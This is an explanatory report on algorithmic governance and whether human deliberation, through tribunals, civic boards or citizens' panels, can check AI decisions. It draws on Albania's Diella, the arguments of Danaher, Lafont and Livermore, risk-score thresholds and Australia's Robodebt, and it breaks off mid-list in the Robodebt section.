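# Correcting algorithmic governance through deliberation: whether human deliberation can serve as a check on AI decisions

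## What algorithmic governance is and what it means to correct it

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer algorithms, including AI, to make or structure decisions that public authorities enforce. For example, a tax office may use software to choose which returns to audit, and a court may consult a reoffending score before setting bail. Public bodies also use such systems for benefits, policing, procurement and city services. One proposal for keeping these systems in check is to leave their decisions open to revision by people who meet, hear reasons and decide together.

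In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher defines an algocracy as a governance system in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and in doing so structure and constrain how people take part. He builds on a distinction from the sociologist A. Aneesh, in which prices constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. The three overlap a good deal, and an algocratic system can operate within an ordinary ministry that keeps all its officials. Danaher uses the word neutrally, although he argues that such systems threaten the legitimacy of public decisions.

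### Albania's virtual minister

Albania is a current example. Its government buys roads, medicines and computers from private firms, mostly through tenders, in which firms submit competing bids. The European Commission regularly notes irregularities in these purchases in its annual reports on the country, which is a candidate for EU membership.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet. According to the German broadcaster DW, Diella began as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) describes the most ambitious version of the plan, in which Diella would manage and award every public tender in which the government contracts private companies. Rama said this would help eliminate corruption.

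A year later very little of it had happened. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, told the network that the project was in development and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Nobody had named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party had taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Anti-corruption prosecutors were investigating managers at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders for a criminal group, though no evidence had emerged that anyone used Diella to do this. According to DW, the work Diella was doing consisted of greeting users of the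 e-Albania portal and giving them simple answers.

The plan changed again in November 2026, when Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported on 17 November that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. In his speech, which the government published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, with data from more than 40 public registers, and supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that decision-making "will remain human". Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports Rama saying that the process will not, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", be closed off on Diella's screen,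 and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand.

The start date for AI in procurement is unclear. In Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised it within the autumn. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn of next year. The later date is more plausible, because in November Rama was still talking about being ready to begin building the new system.

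As of late 2026, Albania has a minister for AI but no working AI system that chooses its suppliers, and the government's proposal has changed somewhat since 2025. It is hard to tell from Rama's statements how much humans would really decide after Diella has supervised both the specification and the scoring of the bids.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military drones classify weapons by how much a human has to do before they fire. Danaher applies this distinction to government, using tax enforcement as his example. In a human-in-the-loop system, an algorithm can select taxpayers for audit only when an official asks it to. A human-on-the-loop system constantly sorts through the data on its own, picks out patterns, and issues recommendations or even arrest warrants and court summonses, which officials choose whether to follow. A human-out-of-the-loop system does the whole job without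 human oversight, and no one can override it, meaning replace its decision with a human one.

Danaher's on-the-loop tax system leaves people slightly more control than the military example, because officials must still carry out its recommendations, whereas an on-the-loop drone strikes unless somebody stops it. The difference matters because busy officials often do nothing. Their inaction prevents an audit if the system needs them to carry it out, but lets the audit go ahead if the system acts unless stopped.

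Diella as Reuters described it in 2025 would have been an out-of-the-loop system, at least if "award" is taken literally. The 2026 version looks like an on-the-loop system, in which an official may object to a contract, or perhaps an in-the-loop one, in which an official must approve each contract.

These labels describe where a person stands in relation to a single decision, not whether that person ever discusses it with anyone else. A system can also have no human involved in its individual decisions while a council that meets every few months has the power to switch it off.

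### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation here means discussion in which people exchange reasons, can change their minds and aim at a joint conclusion. The political theorist John Dryzek proposed in 2009 that it should be inclusive, authentic and consequential. He was thinking of whole political systems, so his criteria need some adjusting to fit a committee, such as a panel reviewing a road tender in which software has scored the bids.

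Inclusion requires that the people affected, and the range of interests and considerations at stake, get a hearing. A panel of procurement officials and software engineers would fail this requirement, however well they argued, if neither the losing bidders nor the villagers along the road had a voice. Three or five people can't reflect the makeup of a population, so it makes sense to judge a small body by whom it hears as well as by who its members are.

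Authentic deliberation changes minds through reflection. Under Dryzek's test, it must be free of coercion and manipulation, and participants must connect what they want for themselves with some idea of the common good. An instruction from the minister fails this test, as does a deal where one member backs a colleague's favourite contractor in return for support on the next tender. A polite, open-ended discussion also fails, though less obviously, if the agency has picked the documents so that only one answer looks reasonable.

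Deliberation is consequential if its conclusion can change what happens. This excludes a seminar on procurement ethics and a hearing held after work has begun. It includes a panel that examines the award closely and upholds it, provided that the award would have been overturned if the panel had concluded otherwise.

### Who does the reviewing

In this report, a reviewing body is any group that deliberates on AI decisions. The main kinds differ in who sits on them and how much they can do.

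A tribunal hears an appeal from someone who has been refused or has lost something, such as a claimant whose benefit has stopped. A judge typically presides, sometimes with one or two specialists, and both sides put their case. The ruling binds the agency, but it normally covers only that claimant. An advisory council has a broader remit but less power. A ministry or police force appoints experts, and perhaps some people from affected groups, to review its systems and give advice, which it doesn't have to follow.

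Civic boards and mini-publics bring in ordinary residents. A civic board is a standing body, often with members appointed by a city council for a few years. Some American cities have one to examine the surveillance technology that their police want to use. Because members stay on, they build up knowledge and can check what a system did a year later. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lottery to mirror the population, who deliberate on a public question. They hear witnesses, talk for several days, write recommendations and disband. Their short service is part of the appeal because they have no career on the board to protect, but it also leaves no one to follow up on the recommendations.

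### What deliberative correction is, and four things it is not

Deliberative correction means changing or stopping an AI decision, the rule behind it or its use as a result of human deliberation. Stopping includes a hold, which suspends a system for a limited time while people examine its effects. Deliberative correction requires both deliberation and a change that results from it, and most things people confuse with it lack one or the other.

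Much of what agencies call human oversight is human review, in which one official checks one output. Where the law gives people a right to have a human look at their case, they generally get this kind of review. The official may be conscientious and may well override the system, but she doesn't have to persuade anyone, and no colleague or claimant is present to point out what she has missed.

A technical audit can measure how often a fraud model flags innocent people and whether it flags one group more than another. Reviewers should have these figures when they deliberate, if they can get them, but they would still have to decide how many innocent families it is acceptable to investigate for each fraud the model catches. An audit also changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Rama's promise that losing bidders will be able to check every page is closer to an audit than to deliberation. Such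 a check could become the first step in a correction if a bidder took what she found to a body that could debate it and reopen the award.

Consultations are harder to distinguish from deliberation. A ministry posts a plan, invites comments and publishes a summary of them, but it remains free to ignore them. It can also ignore its advisory council, so the difference must lie at least partly in what the participants do. Commenters mostly write in separately and never have to answer one another, whereas council members are supposed to reason their way to a shared view. If the ministry drops a scoring rule because its council reasoned its way to an objection, deliberation has corrected the rule, even though the ministry wasn't obliged to listen. Dropping the rule because four thousand angry people wrote in may also be a good result, but that process is more like a petition. Neither process corrects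 anything if the ministry shelves what it receives.

Finally, there are public deliberations about how future AI should behave. Governments and AI companies have brought together groups of ordinary people to say which values a chatbot should follow or which uses of AI the law should permit. These deliberations can be very good, and they are useful evidence on whether lay people can follow the subject, but the participants have no existing decision to correct. Even after a panel writes admirable principles for welfare algorithms, an algorithm may still cut off the wrong person's benefit, and somebody then has to deal with that case or the rule behind it.

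The definition is harder to apply to a small case. A caseworker in a benefits office gets a high fraud-risk score for a family and thinks it looks wrong. She discusses it with two colleagues. One of them trusts the score at first, but then remembers that the software tends to overstate risk after a recent change of address, and agrees with her. The caseworker disregards the score and pays the benefit.

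The colleagues exchanged real reasons, one of them changed his mind, and the outcome for the family was different. But this is still human review with good advice, because the caseworker could have paid the benefit even if both colleagues had disagreed with her. If the office required three caseworkers to agree before anyone departed from a high score, the same conversation would aim at a joint conclusion, the payment would depend on that conclusion, and the process would count as deliberative correction. It would still do poorly on Dryzek's first test, because three people from one office would be discussing a family that had no say. Hearing from the family, or from someone who could speak for it, would improve it. The definition therefore requires that the group reach a conclusion together and that the outcome depend on it, while inclusion is a matter of degree. In both cases, the next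 family with a new address would still get the same bad score.

### Five conditions

For deliberation to work as a check on AI decisions, five things need to be true.

1. There has to be something correctable. When the reviewers meet, the decision, the rule or the use of the system must still be open to change, and they must be able to find out that it exists.
2. The reviewers need enough understanding to judge it. The obstacle is opacity, the property of a decision whose grounds cannot be understood by the people it affects or by those who review it. Danaher points out that some systems rely on factors too complex to put into a human explanation, and that people in or on the loop may then be badly placed to second-guess them.
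3. Their corrections should be an improvement. People can talk themselves out of a right answer as well as a wrong one, and a body that replaces sound decisions with worse ones is a cost to the public. Someone who values participation for its own sake might put up with some of that cost, but presumably not with any amount of it.
4. The reviewers need authority, in the sense that someone has to act on what they conclude. Albania illustrates the difficulty, because a panel that found fault with one of Diella's decisions would currently have no named person to send its finding to.
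5. The reviewers need independence, which means that the system under review doesn't determine what they see, discuss and conclude. Under Rama's November plan, the bidders' files, the technical specification and the evaluation of the bids would all have passed through Diella before any panel opened the folder.

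## The argument that AI decisions must stay open to correction

Meeting those five conditions would take time and money. If a government's software makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, people may reasonably ask why the government should meet them. The usual answer is legitimacy, which Danaher defines as the property that coercive public decision-making must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Legitimacy distinguishes a tax office that takes a fifth of someone's income from a burglar who takes the same amount, even if the burglar would put the money to better use.

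Writers on automation often use the word "legitimacy" loosely, and *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises them for appealing to it without engaging with the political philosophers who have tried to define it. This criticism is harder to make of Danaher, who sets out his argument in numbered premises. The numbering also makes it easier to see where one might disagree.

### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

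Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who are thought to know best. In Danaher's restatement, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others regardless of the procedure that produced them, and we should judge the legitimacy of procedures by whether they reach these outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising such outcomes.
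3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund presents this conclusion as a threat facing anyone who judges governments by their results. To avoid it, he adds a requirement that a procedure must be justifiable to the people subject to it in terms they can understand. Experts may fail this requirement even when they are right, because they may know more than they can put into words or may be able to explain themselves only to other experts.

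Estlund had in mind a stable class of people with generally superior judgment. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, thinks this is too narrow, because a group might be favoured for its knowledge only briefly and on only one kind of decision. On this broader view, the favoured decision-maker need not be human. A ministry that lets software choose whom to audit because the software is more accurate reasons much like one that gives the job to a committee of professors.

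Danaher's own argument is shorter:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on these systems is a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher says "threat" because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure. Caring only about accurate verdicts might mean defending cruelty to witnesses if it improved accuracy, and caring only about respectful treatment might mean defending a process that reliably produced terrible decisions. He finds both positions odd and gives weight to both results and procedure, so a loss of participation counts against a system but doesn't settle whether a government should use it.

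Danaher says taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors behind the software's results, and not merely know that it picks out likely tax evaders. On this view, a state that respects its citizens as moral equals can't coerce them on a general assurance that the system works. They don't need an extremely detailed understanding, however. A shopkeeper facing an audit might need to learn, for instance, that her cash sales and a late return counted against her, so that she could dispute whether those were good reasons, but she wouldn't need to read the code.

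Danaher gives three reasons for the empirical claim that algorithms limit comprehension. Companies protect their systems as trade secrets, and agencies keep theirs confidential so that people can't game them. Machine learning systems derive their own rules from data, and their programmers often can't say why they produce a given output. Finally, each new algorithm is usually built on others, so someone who understands one piece may still be unable to explain the result.

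Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse that uses "chaotic storage". Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so a kettle may end up beside a novel. Workers understand that the purpose is to save space, but they can't find the kettle unless the software plots a route for them. Danaher fears that governments will gradually end up in the same position by adopting simple systems for good reasons and then adding to them until nobody can work without them.

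This part of the argument seems the least secure, because how opaque a system is depends partly on what governments choose to buy. A reoffending score that adds up points for age and previous convictions is easy to explain. A legislature could require such systems, although Danaher expects that they would perform somewhat worse and meet considerable resistance from the companies and agencies involved. Even then, people might fully understand how they were scored and still have no say in the decision.

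One might also object that the real power lies with the programmers and the officials who instruct them, so the algorithm itself isn't the threat. Danaher answers that the systems can develop beyond what their makers understand, and that where they don't, we are back to rule by experts.

### Whether opacity is what makes a decision illegitimate

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov thinks that standards developed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that opponents of algocracy need a new basis for their case.

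The first part of this is plausible, and it makes the demand for openness more precise. If a woman's benefit stops and nobody can tell her why, much of the problem is that she can't show that the reason is mistaken. The agency could fix this by giving her its grounds and a hearing, even if she still didn't understand the mathematics.

The second part of Volkov's objection matters less for existing governments. The software may not owe her an explanation, but the agency that enforces its output does, and did before it bought the software. The objection would have more force against a state where no human had authority over the algorithm. In an ordinary ministry, it's a reason to make the ministry responsible for explaining decisions. The ministry can then decide whether to keep a system that prevents it from doing so.

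In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann argues that people with average mental capacities may have no feasible way of finding out whether an exercise of power is legitimate, partly because injustice can defeat legitimacy and can be hard to detect. This doesn't refute Danaher, who wants people to understand how a decision came about, not necessarily to be able to certify it as legitimate. But it does mean that Danaher can't defend his first premise by saying that everyone must be able to see whether power is legitimate. It also gives a reason to keep decisions open to correction, because if injustice can stay hidden, a government may adopt a system in good faith and discover years later that it was never acceptable. Someone needs to be able to raise the matter then.

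### Shortcuts and blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they live under as at least reasonable. She uses the term "shortcuts" for arrangements that produce decisions faster by bypassing public debate, such as letting experts or a group chosen by lot decide. She objects to shortcuts that require everyone else to defer blindly.

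In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) accepts that people must sometimes defer to others, since nobody has time to study every law. She objects to blind deference, in which people have no reason to expect the other person's decisions to match the ones they would have made themselves with time and the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who picks a party because it shares her values doesn't, even if she knows nothing about the bills it will vote on.

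Two features of this definition matter for algorithms. First, deference can be blind even when people have consented to it. In Lafont's example, people who authorise a dictator to decide everything don't live in a democracy merely because they could withdraw the authorisation later. Second, deference can be blind even when the procedure is accurate. Someone may have excellent grounds for thinking that a procedure gives correct answers and still have no idea whether those answers will fit her own values and aims.

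Nardine Alnemr, another political theorist, adds an "algocratic shortcut" to Lafont's list. Governments defend it much as they defend deference to experts, by pointing to superior knowledge, but software also looks neutral. People who would ask which party an expert supports may not think to ask whose priorities are built into a score. Alnemr also argues that individual rights of appeal don't go far enough. A person may be able to contest an algorithm's decision about her even though the public had no say in whether the state should automate such decisions.

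The extension works better for some algorithms than for others. Suppose a pensions office uses software to apply a formula that parliament debated and passed. A pensioner may not understand the code, but she has some reason to expect the result to follow a rule she could examine and vote to change, so by Lafont's definition she isn't deferring blindly. But a fraud score trained on past investigations, even a very accurate one, gives her no reason to expect that she would agree with the agency's threshold.

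This suggests that Lafont's standard requires less technical understanding than Danaher's. People can rely on a political party, union or charity to examine a system for them, as long as they have some reason to think the organisation shares their values. Danaher would probably still see a problem, because he regards dependence on experts as a compromise we should overcome if we can.

Lafont's standard is demanding in other ways. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a response to her book, points out that citizens disagree in good faith about principles and values, and that they often base political decisions on slim grounds. If legitimacy required everyone to endorse every law, no state would be very legitimate. Lafont accepts that not every citizen will be able to endorse every decision. But she insists that, at least where fundamental rights are at stake, people must be able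 to contest a decision and have it settled on the basis of reasons, rather than being told to accept it because a majority favours it. So her argument starts from the idea that citizens should be the authors of the law, but in practice it supports their right to challenge it.

### Officials who argue back

While Danaher and Lafont focus mainly on what citizens lose, Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is more concerned with what happens to officials. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that liberal democracies depend on friction from the many people in their institutions who argue with one another, talk back to their superiors and go slow on decisions they oppose.

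Economists and lawyers tend to treat such behaviour as a fault. They see it as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a minister, has to make sure that her agents, such as civil servants, carry out her wishes faithfully. Livermore replies that in a liberal democracy even an elected government ought to meet some resistance from its own institutions. Having to persuade them slows the government down and gives some protection against hasty or tyrannical uses of power.

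Livermore's argument applies even to an algorithm with no defects. If a government narrowed the grounds for asylum one evening, a deportation system that never misread a file and explained every step in plain language could issue forty thousand removal orders by morning, all of them correct under the new rule. With human caseworkers, some would ask for legal advice, a few would refuse or go to the newspapers, and lawyers would have several weeks to reach a judge. The automated system removes this delay. Better explanations might satisfy Danaher, but they wouldn't restore the delay, and Livermore thinks that improving the algorithms will make the problem worse because governments will find it harder to resist using them everywhere.

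He therefore distinguishes algocracy from what he calls "algoarchy". He uses "algocracy" only for systems in which algorithms support public administration within genuinely human institutions, a narrower sense than Danaher's neutral one. In an algoarchy, those sites of resistance are gone, and nothing interrupts the authority of the few people at the top.

Having a human in the loop doesn't by itself prevent algoarchy. If a thousand clerks each worked alone, approving the software's recommendations, Livermore would regard this as merely formal human control. He wants to preserve places where people can contest decisions and often do. His argument therefore supports deliberation more directly than it supports individual human review.

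*Erasing Agonism* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing algorithmic governance with the scheme of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted subjects to submit to an almost unlimited sovereign. It argues that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation more than Hobbes's scheme does.

Livermore allows for differences between fields. He thinks relying more on algorithms may be defensible in Albania's procurement, given the corruption. But he argues that some contracts may help to integrate a community newly entering political life, and that software may be unable to tell these from contracts an official corruptly steers to a relative. The example is slightly uncomfortable, since most people caught steering contracts could probably claim they were integrating a community.

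A more general weakness of friction is that it protects whatever officials happen to want to protect. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials across the South obstructed the ruling for more than a decade. A caseworker who can make allowances for a family in trouble can also be harsh with a family she dislikes. So resistance alone isn't enough to recommend an institution. We want officials who resist to explain why to people who might disagree with them, as they would in deliberation.

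Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, takes the more deflationary view that bureaucracies are already in effect algorithms, so automating them "simply removes bureaucrats and paper". This is partly right, because a clerk who applies a points table has little room to dissent. But Livermore wants to keep the bureaucrats. On Livermore's view, how much is lost by automating an office depends on how freely people there argued beforehand, and in some offices hardly anything will be lost.

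The friction argument also supports a somewhat different remedy from the earlier ones, a body with the power to put decisions on hold. An individual right of appeal wouldn't have done much about the forty thousand removal orders, at least not quickly enough. A hold would have restored some of the lost delay, although a panel that meets a few times a year is a poor substitute for a large number of stubborn officials.

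### The case for leaving the algorithm alone

Danaher himself gives much of the case for algocratic systems. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and software can find patterns across financial records that no inspector would notice. In some fields, statistical methods have long predicted better than human experts. Automation may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that limiting human discretion can protect minorities from officials' implicit biases, and he suspects that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because designers can build the same biases into the software, but he thinks it shows that resisting algorithms altogether could sacrifice procedural fairness as well as good results. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, finds troubling implications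 for social justice in Danaher's argument, but he too thinks governments have good reasons to rely on algorithmic decision support.

In some cases, these benefits could surely outweigh the loss of participation. Few people would want a citizens' debate over the timing of each traffic light. But much depends on whether we are asking if a government should use an algorithm or if it should stop people from challenging the algorithm's decisions.

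Suppose that caseworkers wrongly stop 80 of every 1,000 benefits they review, and that software wrongly stops only 30. This is a strong argument for using the software, but not for denying those 30 people an appeal. If appeals restore 20 of the 30 benefits and mistakenly reverse 5 sound decisions, 15 mistakes remain, half as many as before. If appeals instead restore 5 and mistakenly reverse 40, there are 65 mistakes, more than twice as many as the software made alone, and the appeals also cost money to run. So the software's better outcomes count against correction only where people correct its decisions poorly or at great expense. Evidence that algorithms make good decisions doesn't show how well people correct them.

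Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics and politics of technology, went further in 2020 and offered what he called a "shallow defence" of a technocracy of artificial intelligence. He imagined AI that could form better policy than politicians, and argued that objections based on participation, transparency and accountability needn't rule out such a system. He required that mechanisms for control and backup exist and that humans keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals, which leaves room for correction, but mostly at the level of those goals.

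This division is flawed because a goal doesn't determine how to pursue it. Suppose parliament sets the goal of reducing benefit fraud. One setting of the software catches 90 of every 100 frauds and sends investigators to 2,000 innocent households. A stricter setting catches 70 and sends investigators to 400 innocent households. Both settings serve the goal. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how to treat innocent people, which is at least as political as the goal itself. Under Sætra's scheme, that judgment might never be debated. Parliament could state its priorities more fully, but it's hard to foresee every such choice before the system is running.

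The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich criticises the reformers on other grounds. He argues against "democratising AI" if this means involving more people in more decisions about how organisations develop and use it. Participation takes time and resources, and he doubts that it is the right response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather make governments' existing agencies and administrative processes more democratic.

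This is a good objection to sending every risk score to a citizens' panel. Most people don't want to spend their free time reviewing procurement software, and those who do may not be representative. The objection applies much less to requiring an agency to answer when someone challenges a decision. A working appeals process is one way to make administration more democratic, and it takes people's time only when something seems to have gone wrong.

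### Whether a citizens' panel is another shortcut

Lafont's argument against algorithms also raises a problem for proposals to correct them through a mini-public. She regards a panel with the power to decide as another shortcut, because everyone outside it has to defer to a few people chosen by lot.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, considers the two main reasons for giving such panels power. One is that deliberation filters raw opinions into considered ones. The other is that random selection makes the panel mirror the population. She argues that neither reason justifies handing over decisions, and that the two undermine each other.

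If the panel deserves power because it decides well, some other group might decide better. Courts, for example, exclude biased jurors instead of trying to mirror the public. If the panel deserves power because it resembles the public, it becomes less representative as its members learn things the public doesn't know. Lafont warns that panels that claim to speak for the people after this change could become "the ultimate usurpers".

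Suppose a panel of forty residents spends four days studying a fraud model and votes 24 to 16 that its false alarm rate is acceptable. A claimant who wasn't on the panel knows that the majority and the minority heard the same evidence. Unless she looks into their reasons, she has no more reason to think that the 24 share her values than that the 16 do. If she does look into them and agrees with the majority, she is trusting her own judgment rather than the panel's, as Lafont points out.

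One reply is that a body that can only reopen decisions requires less deference than one that makes them. If the forty residents can require the agency to reconsider the model in public, the claimant doesn't have to accept their verdict on it. Responsibility for the final decision stays with an authority that voters can remove, at least indirectly. Lafont similarly proposes that panels should help minorities challenge majority opinion, alert citizens when policy departs from what they want, and draw attention to important matters that few people know about. An agency's obscure scoring system would be a good example of such a matter.

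Reopening a decision in public also makes a correction more likely to last, because people will already have heard the argument for it. The philosopher Philip Pettit once proposed a commission, partly representative of the people, to oversee criminal sentencing and keep it away from politicians who exploit public anger. Lafont objects that informing only the commission leaves the public as open to manipulation as before. The same could happen with a reoffending score. If a panel quietly relaxes the score and a released prisoner then commits a murder, the panel's reasons will be new to nearly everyone, and a politician can quickly have the change reversed.

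This reply has limits, because a panel that refuses to reopen a decision has in effect made one, and the person who complained must accept it. Lafont admits this of panels that screen citizens' proposals before parliament considers them. These panels have some decision-making power, since the proposals they reject go no further, but she accepts this because the arrangement as a whole gives citizens more influence. For AI decisions, this suggests that a panel shouldn't be the only route to a review. Anyone it turns away should still be able to go to a court or an ombudsman.

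Reopening a decision can also settle it through delay. A six-month hold on a fraud model means six months without its investigations, and a hold on a road contract may bankrupt the bidder. The people affected have to defer to the panel for as long as the hold lasts. A hold should therefore be short, and the panel should have to give reasons for it, though even a short hold requires more deference than a request to reconsider.

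Lafont's argument is strongest where giving power to a panel takes it away from voters, but the threshold in the fraud model was chosen by an official or a contractor. Lafont allows that panels might legitimately share power with institutions, such as courts, that for good reasons don't depend on citizens' direct approval, because this needn't make the system less democratic. It's hard to see how letting a panel of forty residents set the threshold, instead of a contractor, would leave the public with less control than it had. She could fairly answer that the panel would still be a shortcut, even if a slightly better one, and that its existence may become an excuse for never holding the wider debate.

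So the reply only partly succeeds. A power to reopen decisions imposes less on everyone else, provided that the panel isn't the only route to reopening them and that its holds expire. A power to decide needs further justification, and the low standard set by existing practice provides some, but perhaps not enough.

### A right to contest, a duty to give reasons, or a power to decide

The right to contest AI decisions has the widest support. Danaher considers it necessary for participation and Lafont for self-government, while Livermore supports it as a form of friction. Defenders of algorithms have little reason to oppose it as long as the corrections are competent and affordable.

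Openness to correction is of little use unless the agency has a duty to give reasons. A claimant who is told only that her benefit has stopped, or that "the system identified an elevated risk", has little or nothing to argue with. The agency has to give grounds specific enough that she could show them to be wrong. It should also have to defend its choice of rule, since in the fraud example a score could follow the rule perfectly and still rest on a threshold that few people would accept. If a system is too opaque for the agency to give such grounds, it would be unsuitable for the decision, however accurate it is, unless the stakes were very low.

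None of these arguments shows that deliberators should have a general power to decide. A panel that deliberated in private and didn't explain its verdict would fail Danaher's test of comprehension as badly as an algorithm would, and it would ask for the blind deference that Lafont rejects. Lafont describes, but doesn't endorse, an intermediate arrangement in which a supreme court would have to address a panel's recommendation and explicitly justify any ruling against it. If an agency had the same duty, deliberators could force it to answer publicly without taking over its job.

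That may be enough for arguments about policy, which can continue for years, but not for someone who needs the money this month. The political theorist Robert Goodin has objected that a right to challenge laws in court is little consolation to those who lose there. Lafont disagrees, because the losers still get a reasoned judgment that they can use to reopen the debate and try to win over their fellow citizens. This is a fair answer to a campaign group that has lawyers and can wait. But a family whose benefit has wrongly stopped needs the money to pay the rent, so in individual cases the right to contest has to include access to someone who can restore the payment.

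## What a correction can change: one decision, the rule behind it, or the use of the system

Deliberation can work as a check only if it can still change a decision, the rule behind it or the use of the system. A tribunal that restores one claimant's benefit changes a decision. An agency that stops treating a recent change of address as a sign of fraud changes a rule, which helps everyone who has just moved. If the agency goes back to letting investigators choose their cases, it changes the use of the system.

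Demands for a right to contest AI often leave it unclear which of these changes they cover. In 2019 the Australian government proposed, as a principle of AI ethics, that people should be able to challenge "the use or output" of an algorithm, which seems to leave out the rule behind the output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 public submissions on the proposal. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but saw it as a way to protect individuals and expected it to need the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Those processes are mostly complaints and appeals, which deal with one case at a time.

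A system's faults can also be divided into factual errors and wrong aims. A system makes a factual error when it treats something false as true, for example by recording that a claimant lives with a partner who left in March. It has a wrong aim when it pursues something it shouldn't, or strikes a bad balance between worthwhile goals. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) draws a similar line between administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, and political ones, where officials have failed to settle how to weigh equity against efficiency.

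A decision or a rule can have either fault. If a rule is based on a false assumption about the people it covers, the error recurs in case after case. The distinction between factual errors and faulty aims matters because evidence can settle a factual dispute, at least in principle, while people have to argue about an aim. An unlawful decision can involve either fault, since officials may fail to establish a fact in the way the law requires or may pursue an aim that parliament has ruled out.

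### What a threshold decides

Risk scores in criminal courts show how a choice of aim can look like a technical setting. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that these tools give a probability, such as a 65% chance that someone will reoffend. Somebody then has to decide which probabilities count as high risk. A lower threshold catches more people who would reoffend but also flags more who would not, the same trade-off as with the fraud software.

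Suppose a court uses a tool to score 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would reoffend if released before trial and 800 would not. The figures are invented, but the tool predicts about as well as real ones.

| Threshold for "high risk" | Reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 60 | 280 | 66% |
| 35% | 80 | 120 | 80 | 80% |
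| Flag nobody | 0 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

The court can't use accuracy to choose a row, because accuracy gives equal weight to missing a reoffender and wrongly flagging a defendant, and hardly anyone believes these errors are equally bad. The 35% threshold, which would keep 160 people in jail, is as accurate as flagging nobody, which would release everyone.

Lowering the threshold from 35% to 20% flags 60 more people who would reoffend and 200 more who would not. If the court detains everyone flagged, the change is an improvement only if releasing someone who would reoffend is more than three and a third times as bad as detaining someone needlessly.

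Suppose the score is well calibrated, meaning that 20% of the people who score 20% would reoffend, and so on. A court that sets its threshold at probability *p* is indifferent about detaining someone who scores exactly *p*, so *p* times the harm of a miss must equal (1 − *p*) times the harm of a needless detention. The court is therefore treating a miss as (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a needless detention, even if the judges have never thought about this ratio. At a threshold of 20%, a miss is treated as four times as bad, and at 35%, a little under twice as bad.

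Researchers often report AUC, a measure that covers all possible thresholds and so doesn't require choosing one. It runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, and the tool in the table would score about 0.71. A higher AUC would generally mean better trade-offs, but it wouldn't determine which one to accept. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

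This seems right, but the data still matter. Reviewers who didn't know about the 280 people could hardly weigh their interests. Some disagreements about values might also shrink once everyone had seen the table. Using the data is also a choice, because they usually record arrests rather than crimes, and police make more arrests where they patrol more heavily.

An individual appeal is badly suited to correcting this kind of fault. A defendant who scores 22% can't show that the score is mistaken, because it may well be right. She objects to the threshold the court set, and a judge deciding only her case usually has no power to change it for everyone else.

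### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, and its main fault lay in a rule. Before it began, the government already compared claimants' reported earnings with tax records. Where the two differed most, a compliance officer would review the file by hand, often asking the claimant and her employer for details. Robodebt started in 2015, moved online in 2016 and removed most of this work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of officials involved in the scheme, sets out the method:

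1. Take the person's income for the whole year from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
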